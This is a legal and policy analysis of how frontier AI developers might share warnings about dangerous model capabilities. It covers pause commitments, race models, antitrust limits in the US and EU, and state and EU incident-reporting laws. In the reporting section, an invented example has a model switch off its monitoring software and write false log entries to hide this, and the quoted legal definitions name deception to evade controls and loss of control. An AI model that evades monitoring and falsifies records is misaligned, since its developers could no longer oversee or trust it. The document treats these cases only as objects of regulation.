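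| Test conditions | Eight hours per task, a command line, no internet access, safeguards switched off | The prompts and supporting software that raised the score |
| Where it appeared | Late in training, before any fine-tuning for security work | Architecture, training data and training techniques |
| Models to test | Any model that reaches a stated score on a shared general benchmark | Exact size and computing power, which only the auditor sees |
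| Exposure | No customers have access, and there is no sign of theft | Details of the sender's security |
| Reply and update | Acknowledge within 24 hours and send the auditor a test result within seven days; next update on 15 March | Release dates and other commercial plans |

The notice has no field asking recipients to pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that, because of competition law, developers discussing dangerous findings avoid encouraging one another to pause. In this design, the duty to pause comes from a commitment each company has already made, and the notice supplies only the evidence.

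The test conditions are the hardest field to write. A model's score depends heavily on the tools, prompts and time it gets, so a recipient that tests its model with weaker supporting software may get a score of zero and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. But sharing the software that raised the score is risky, because it would also be useful to someone who had stolen a model. The auditor could solve this by running the same test, with the same software, on each recipient's systems and giving the recipient only the result. Every recipient would have to give the auditor access. The test may still need adjusting, because experts told O'Brien and colleagues that an evaluation built for one company's model is not always easy to apply to another's.

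Repeating the test carries its own risk. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study it. If a notice leads five companies to draw out the same dangerous behaviour, there are five more chances of an accident. Recipients should have an isolated test environment ready before they begin.

### Which models count as similar

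Alaga and Schuett leave open how to decide which models are "similar" to the one that failed, and each of the measures they mention has a weakness.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and governments have used it to decide which models to regulate. In 2024 the general threshold in US policy was 10^26 training operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a thousandth of that, because policymakers expected much smaller models to be dangerous in that field. O'Brien and colleagues point out that computing power only approximates capability, which only approximates risk. Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computing, and can add abilities after training by fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. A threshold that covers every similar model today may therefore miss one next year.

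Architecture and training data may explain more, but companies guard both closely, and no one knows in advance which part of the data produced a capability. Two models with nearly identical designs could differ because one company included a large collection of security reports in its training data.

Developers could instead count a model as similar if it does about as well on the same dangerous capability test. This measures the danger directly and reveals no trade secrets. However, Alaga and Schuett want developers to stop work on similar models before the same capability emerges in them, and a test could miss those models, because a model halfway through training may not yet show a capability that it would show a month later.

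A workable rule could use a broad measure to decide which models need testing, and the test result to decide which must stop. Suppose a notice covers 12 models at five companies, selected by their general benchmark scores. The companies test all 12 within a week and find that two have the capability. Those two stop. The other ten continue, but their developers repeat the test after each agreed increase in training. If a company cannot finish a test by the deadline, it pauses that model until it can. The rule would stop fewer models than a blanket pause, but a capability may emerge between tests.

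### Whether a warning speeds up the race

Rivals learn from a notice that someone has built a more capable model, and they may respond by working faster and taking less care. Some of the best-known models of AI competition support this objection.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gives up some performance for safety. The team with the highest remaining performance wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster. The abstract reports, as a surprising result, that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can be careful and still win, but if it knows the rival is close, a little extra caution would lose it the race.

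The model compares three conditions, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. An invented case shows the difference. Two teams care only about winning without a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and safety costs one point of capability for each point, up to a maximum of 1, at which disaster is impossible. Solving the model for these two teams gives the following risks of disaster:

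| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

Most of the increase comes from teams learning how capable their own models are, which a developer does whenever it tests its model. A notice can add only the last part of the increase, from 33% to 42%, but that is still a change for the worse.

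*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. It drops the assumption that the best performer always wins and lets luck play a part. How much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

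It is unclear which case describes AI companies. Amodei says they are close, and closeness makes the knowledge dangerous. But if customers can switch easily between products of similar quality, a lead of a few weeks is worth little, so decisiveness is low. Decisiveness would be high if the first company to automate AI research could pull away from the others. Companies that expect this have the strongest reason to race after a notice.

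Some experimental evidence also supports the objection. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices in a simplified race, in which pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development. A notice may show its recipients that they are behind. However, the experiment tested individuals in a game, whereas a company has a board, lawyers and staff who may object.

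A different kind of model supports the opposite conclusion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm may therefore keep pace with safety, knowing that its rival would respond to a breach by racing.

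Secrecy weakens that restraint. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. It can race for all that time before its rival notices, and gain a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find three possible outcomes, depending on the risk of disaster:

- If the risk is low, the firms will not pace themselves, however short the delay before each sees the other's progress.
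- If the risk is intermediate, they can do so only when the delay is short enough.
- If the risk is high, they can do so whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedding outside evaluators in the companies would make pacing possible in more circumstances by shortening the delay. Pacing would still not be certain, because in their model both firms racing remains a stable outcome for any delay. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they found that when the risk is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither can see clearly whether the other has stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

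The models' results differ partly because they describe different decisions. In the race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the other's choice. Frontier developers make such choices repeatedly, and a pause commitment gives them a way to respond to each other. All these models also assume that competitors already understand the risk. A notice can change their estimate of the risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a higher risk favours restraint.

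The sender can reduce the danger by limiting what the notice reveals. Rivals need to know what to test for and how severe the result was, but not who is ahead, by how much, or when the model will launch. Reporting through a third party without naming the company withholds some of that information. The notice should also include a way for rivals to verify that the sender has stopped, because a rival that hears only about the new capability has good reason to hurry.

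Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on competition between great powers, analyses a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. AI developers could try a similar exchange in which the leader offers safety techniques, though a company that hopes to overtake the leader may want more than that.

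### False alarms sent to slow rivals

A developer could also exaggerate or invent a finding to make its competitors pause. Alaga and Schuett worry that companies in the lead would do this to protect their position, and that companies that have fallen behind would do it too.

Whether a deliberate false alarm helps the sender depends on whether the sender has to stop as well. Suppose a company is two months ahead and its false alarm stops its rivals for two months. If it also stops, its lead is still two months, and it has delayed its own next product. If it secretly continues, its lead grows to four months. A company six months behind can gain without breaking any rule if its weaker model does not count as similar, because it can train for two months while the leader waits and reduce the gap to four months. A company might also accept a pause of its own to delay a rival's launch.

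Companies can send true findings for strategic reasons too. The literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a study of research races between firms, lists signalling strength and driving out risk-averse competitors among the reasons firms disclose results. A company that warns others its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's ability. Recipients should therefore judge a notice by its evidence rather than by guessing the sender's motives.

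The most direct way to check a warning is for an outside evaluator to repeat the test on the sender's model. Recipients cannot disprove the warning by testing their own models, because a negative result may mean only that those models are different. The evaluator should also confirm that the sender has stopped training. Alaga and Schuett add that faking a result would probably require several teams to cooperate, so a whistleblower programme makes the attempt riskier for managers.

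Checking a warning takes time, and a real danger could spread in the meantime. The status field in the notice allows a compromise in which a preliminary notice obliges recipients to test their own models, and only a confirmed one can oblige them to pause. Rivals would then lose a week to testing over a false alarm instead of months of training, and the sender would have to let in an evaluator who might expose the false alarm.

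Repeated false alarms would also make developers take genuine ones less seriously, which Alaga and Schuett compare to the boy who cried wolf. Participants could agree on a penalty for a company that fabricates a result or secretly continues training. The penalty should not apply to a company that honestly reports a result the evaluator fails to reproduce, or developers will wait until they are certain before warning anyone.

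## Staying within competition law when rivals share warnings

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, requires rival companies to decide for themselves what to make, when to release it and what to charge. A warning gives a company information about a product a rival is still developing, and a pause reduces what both companies offer customers. A court could see the warning and the pause together as an agreement not to compete.

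Fear of such a ruling can stop companies from cooperating even where the law would allow it. Dangerous findings usually concern unreleased models, but OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released ones in their 2025 joint safety evaluation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that this fear may be the reason.

### The American and European tests

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A claimant must prove that separate companies agreed, openly or tacitly, and that their agreement unreasonably restrained competition. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification for them. Agreements between competitors to limit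 output are usually illegal per se too.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by trade associations, and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach a full agreement. When the object is to restrict competition, the European Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover. American developers sell their models in Europe, so the article can apply to them too. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a very similar prohibition.

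The legal risk increases as companies move from sharing facts to coordinating what they do:

| Act | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a safety fact, such as a test result | Rule of reason; low risk if the fact reveals nothing about prices, output or release plans | Low risk if the fact is not commercially sensitive; even one exchange about future plans can be a concerted practice |
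| Announcing one's own pause | Lawful if the company decided alone, because there is no agreement | Usually lawful if the company decided alone and the announcement is public |
| Agreeing to pause together | Probably a limit on output, which a court may condemn per se | Probably a restriction by object, unless the companies prove that an exemption applies |

Companies that receive a message also face some risk. If a company receives a rival's commercial plans and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it took the plans into account unless it distanced itself from the exchange.

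An announcement is legally riskier when it depends on what rivals do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Competition authorities have treated some conditional statements as invitations to collude. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war. Valassis settled the case, which the FTC had brought under Section 5 of the FTC Act. That law does not require an agreement, so the FTC did not have to show that the rival had accepted.

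Felstead also assesses Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, while a contract between developers raises the most. Using a mutual auditor is easier to defend because each developer signs only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work. The deeper difficulty, he points out, is that duties to notify, verification and penalties make a pause credible but also prove that the companies have an agreement.

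### Safety as a defence in the United States

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition serves the public. A developer that defended a joint pause by saying competition had become too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

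In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output. He thinks they are protected by the ancillary restraints doctrine, under which courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that supports a wider, legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is less optimistic. He says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He also says the companies made trouble for themselves by calling for a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols that would delay releases as a consequence.

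Bergmayer's advice helps only if the developers' joint work is genuine and requires the delay. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation between teams. That reasoning is hard to extend to AI developers, since each can build a model alone.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the people at risk are mostly not customers of any AI company. But a company could face years of litigation before it found out, including class actions and claims by state attorneys general, who can sue even when the federal agencies choose not to. If it lost, it could owe triple damages.

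### Exemptions in EU law

EU law gives a good purpose more room. Under Article 101(3), companies may keep a restrictive agreement if they can prove all four of the following:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies can still compete over a substantial part of the products.

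In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as customers' lower electricity bills, and the manufacturers continued to compete on price and quality. A pause could resemble this agreement if it covered one dangerous capability, ended when the developers had fixed the problem, and left them free to compete on everything else. If all the leading developers stopped all frontier training, they would struggle to meet the third and fourth conditions.

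The EU also has a block exemption for joint research and development, which spares companies from proving the four conditions. For competitors, it generally applies only up to a combined market share of 25%, and it excludes agreements that limit output. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that some restrictions with a legitimate public aim fall outside Article 101, but it ruled in 2023 that this does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

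Companies can also break the law by agreeing on too little safety. According to Clubic, the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Developers that adopt a common safety standard should therefore make it a minimum that any of them may exceed.

### Ways to lower the risk

The simplest precaution is for each developer to write its own pause commitment and decide alone when to apply it. To infer an agreement between rivals, US courts look for evidence beyond similar behavior, such as private meetings beforehand or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Developers should therefore avoid negotiating the wording of their commitments with each other, and record their own reasons for each pause. With separate commitments, however, any developer can withdraw,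 and developers cannot require each other to prove that they have stopped.

A third party can carry the warnings instead. Alaga and Schuett hope this would avoid antitrust problems but say they are not antitrust experts, and older case law gives reason for doubt. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same demands in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor went along with the demands knowing that the others had received them. An intermediary is safer if it passes on test results and leaves each developer to decide what to do. But it then loses the power to order a pause, which was the mutual auditor's main attraction.

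Senders can also leave out commercial details and keep the notice away from the people who plan products, as in the model notice above. A test score is still sensitive, because it also shows how capable the sender's next model is. The sender can reveal less by reporting only that the model crossed a threshold, but recipients then learn less about the danger.

#### Advance guidance

A company can describe a planned arrangement to the US Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The letter does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private claimants. Getting one takes too long when a warning is urgent, so developers should request a letter covering the whole notice system before they need to use the system.

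Companies have little general guidance. The two US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Comments closed in May, and no replacement had been issued by July, according to aicentral's commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance by October. A 2014 statement by both agencies still offers some reassurance about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but Mondaq cautions that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

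The European Commission can give informal guidance on new legal questions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority invites companies to discuss planned environmental agreements with it, and could make the same offer for AI safety agreements.

#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors. The president or a delegate must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the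 section to let companies coordinate the supply of medical goods during the pandemic.

Such an agreement could cover joint pauses as well as warnings, without a new law. It would best fit a finding about cyberattacks, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. But the government would have to set up the agreement before a dangerous finding arrives, and President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The agreement's legal defence against competition claims also would not apply in Europe.

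#### A new safe harbour

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent process with time limits and reviews. A law that required developers to pause when their models crossed a threshold would be simpler, since developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Congress would have to pass either measure, and a company would still be exposed to liability under Article 101.

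### The cyber information-sharing law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes without violating US antitrust law. The Act lapsed in September 2025, and ABA Banking Journal's *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework* (2026) reported in February that Congress had renewed it until September 30. Congress has since extended it again, but only through December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by early November, so developers should prepare for another lapse.

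Even while the Act is in force, it covers only part of what a notice might contain:

- It probably covers a specific software flaw that a model discovered, a way past a security control, or technical traces of an attack.
- It may not cover a finding that an unreleased model *can* discover such flaws, because the finding describes a capability and not a particular threat to a computer system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the current wording covers safety research shared between developers, but recommends an express exemption for AI.
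- It does not cover a finding that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, unless the finding also involves a threat to computer systems.
- It does not cover a joint pause. The Act expressly does not permit exchanges about "future competitive planning".

### Talks, a lawsuit and bills in 2026

In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI helped shape its language, and Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). US antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, but not a private deal they make while waiting for an answer.

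In his September 12 essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of paying customers. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public replies Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis posted on the day of the essay. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

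Public replies alone are weak evidence of an agreement, but the companies have also talked to each other. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had discussed pausing development with companies including Anthropic and Google. These discussions do not prove that anyone agreed to pause, but they give the plaintiffs a reason to demand records of them. If several companies paused soon afterwards, it would also be harder to explain the pauses as independent decisions.

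US officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation, though Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Neither statement settles whether a joint pause counts as such work.

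Congress has considered narrower protection. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in defence legislation earlier in the year. In the House, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed protecting companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith, as well as those that coordinate strategies to reduce the risks through delay, which would directly address joint pauses. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and the defence bill was still unfinished in early November. After the midterm elections, Crowell & Moring predicted in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the new Democratic majorities would press for laws on frontier AI safety, but considered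 the laws' scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### Two sample messages

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks without human guidance. Its security team could send this message to its counterparts at two rivals:

> In a preliminary test, one of our models found and exploited unknown flaws in server software without human guidance. It had a command line, eight hours per task and no internet access. An outside evaluator is repeating the test and can give you the tasks. We suggest that you test comparable models in an isolated environment. Please do not send us your release plans.

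This message carries a low risk under both laws. It contains no prices, dates or plans, and each recipient decides what to do with it. Knowing that the sender has such a model is still commercially useful, so recipients should keep the message away from their product teams. The 2015 Act might not cover this message. It would probably cover sharing the flaws themselves, but the makers of the software should hear about them first.

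The developer's chief executive might instead write to the other two:

> Our model has failed a cyberattack test. We will stop training on Monday if you both do the same. Let's hold all new releases until June, and speak on Friday about when to restart.

The test result is the same, but this message proposes a limit on output, fixes release dates and makes one company's pause depend on the others'. If the rivals accept, even just by stopping on Monday, a US court could find a per se violation of Section 1. If they ignore the message, the FTC could still treat it as an invitation to collude. In the EU, a rival that said nothing and then delayed its release could have trouble showing that it had decided alone.

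The recipients should refuse the proposal in writing and tell their lawyers, but still test their own models. If a test meets the condition in a recipient's own pause commitment, that company should pause and record the result as its reason. The sender can also pause without waiting for an answer.

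## Reporting to governments

Reporting to a government avoids most problems with competition law, because a developer that reports a danger as the law requires has not made an agreement with its rivals. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted reporting requirements for developers of the most capable models. But a reporting law can support a coordinated pause only if it covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone and the authority can pass the warning on to other developers.

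### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported in March that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed amendments that brought most of the New York law into line with California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are now similar enough to amount to a national standard.

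All three apply to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also repeat California's definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word. It covers four kinds of event:

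- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

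A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

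These thresholds are high, and the wording leaves unclear whether a developer must report an incident that falls below them. Suppose a model attacks a chain of shops without human oversight, costing it $200 million and injuring nobody. The developer could argue that it has nothing to report because the damage is far below $1 billion. A regulator could reply that the attack might easily have cost more, so the risk materialised despite the smaller loss.

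The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally begins at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists tracking and reporting serious incidents among the article's four main duties. The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets more exact deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts the Code as adequate for showing compliance, and the Code's reporting duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act.

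According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, serious incidents under the Code include deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights. A theft of weights is therefore reportable in Europe even if nobody is hurt, whereas in the three American states it is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

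### The duties side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the deadlines below are for signatories of the Code |
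| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, including a major cybersecurity breach |
| Clock starts | On "discovering" the incident | On determining that an incident has occurred, or on learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | On learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | On becoming aware of the model's known or reasonably suspected involvement |
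| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (one body), and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
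| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

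In all three states, only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face these penalties. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the attorney general cannot fine them under these laws for failing to do so. The American penalties are also small for large developers. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could owe $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU.

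The same state penalties apply when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework includes a pause commitment, the attorney general can sue the company for breaking it. The company can, however, rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of penalties may also lead cautious lawyers to keep firm commitments out of the framework.

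Illinois delays its rules on frameworks and audits until 2028. The delay does not cover incident reporting requirements, so developers should plan to comply with them from January 2027.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets incident-reporting deadlines separate from the Code's. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days for a possible death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own frontier model may have to report under both sets of rules.

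### When a developer "discovers" an incident

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but does not define "discovering". A lawyers' checklist published on Mondaq advises companies to define the term themselves, which lets each company choose when its deadline begins.

Suppose a model switches off its monitoring software during ordinary coding work and writes false log entries to hide this. At least four dates could count as the discovery:

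| Date | What happens | California deadline if this is the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Software records the false entries, but nobody reads them | March 16 |
| March 4 | An engineer reads the log and tells a manager that something is wrong | March 19 |
| March 12 | The safety team concludes that the model probably deceived the company | March 27 |
| March 30 | An investigation confirms the deception and finds that it materially increased catastrophic risk | April 14 |

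The developer has a fair argument for the last date, because it did not know until then that the event met every part of the definition. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) similarly reads the California law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, the state could wait more than six weeks to learn of a deceptive model, and a company could postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation open. But if the deadline ran from the first date, a company could miss it before anyone knew there was anything to report.

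New York and Illinois avoid most of this by counting the deadline from when the developer had facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. In the example, that was no later than March 12, so the report would be due by March 15. A regulator might argue for March 4, which would make it due on March 7, but the dispute would then be over about a week instead of a month.

Even so, the old problem remains in the most urgent cases. All three states require a 24-hour warning when a developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which contains the state's reporting rules, uses the reasonable-belief test for the ordinary 72-hour report but relies on the undefined word "discovers" for the emergency warning. A company might therefore have to file the 72-hour report while denying that it had discovered any imminent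 danger.

American health privacy rules offer a better definition of discovery. They treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that anyone in the organisation, other than the person responsible, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under that rule, the California developer would have until March 19 at the latest, and it could not gain time by failing to read its logs.

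California's legislature would probably have to make any change to the meaning of "discover" in SB 53. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services write rules recognising equivalent federal standards, and it requires a yearly review of three definitions, but "discover" is not among them. New York's regulator has a general power to write rules, a difference that the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes.

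A developer has little reason to wait for certainty before reporting. The first report needs only the date, a short statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies and, in California, whether the model was in internal use. In each state the developer may file an amended report later, while the EU Code requires follow-up reports until the incident is resolved, according to AI Frontiers. Under the Code, a company that reasonably suspects its model of seriously disrupting critical infrastructure also has two days to report this after becoming aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

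### Dangerous findings that have harmed nobody

None of the four regimes requires a prompt report when an evaluation shows that a model has a dangerous capability. Applied to some invented events, the rules give these results:

| Event | Incident report in California, New York and Illinois? | Incident report under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks alone | No | No |
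| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A model at ordinary work disables its monitoring and hides this | Yes, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it leads to a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| The model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes one death | Yes | Yes, within 10 days |

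The first row describes the kind of finding that triggers most pause commitments. The California Legislature seems to have wanted broader reporting. It wrote in SB 53's findings that timely incident reporting lets the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, but the bill's definition of an incident does not include the emergence of a capability.

The exception for deception is also narrow, because it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. This spares the authorities thousands of reports about models that did what testers were trying to make them do, but those tests are also the most likely to catch a deceptive model before release.

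Governments may still learn of a dangerous finding by slower routes. In California, New York and Illinois, large developers must send the authority a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, normally every three months. A developer that finds a dangerous capability on January 5 and files its next summary on March 31 would report the finding 85 days after making it. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the authority's agreement. The duty covers only risks from internal use, so a developer could leave out a model that it has tested but not put into use.

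Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. In the EU, signatories of the Code send the AI Office a fuller report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market, according to ALLAI. This gives a regulator a chance to object to the release, but it does little to support a pause in training, because by then rivals may have spent months building the same capability.

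### Whether the authority can warn other developers

If a developer does report an incident in time, California and Illinois allow officials to pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Neither law mentions other developers. Rivals cannot get the report through a public records request because it is exempt, and even the copies California's lawmakers receive may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). If California officials gave the report to one developer anyway, they might lose the right to withhold it from everyone else, because disclosure to one member of the public can waive an exemption under the state's records law.

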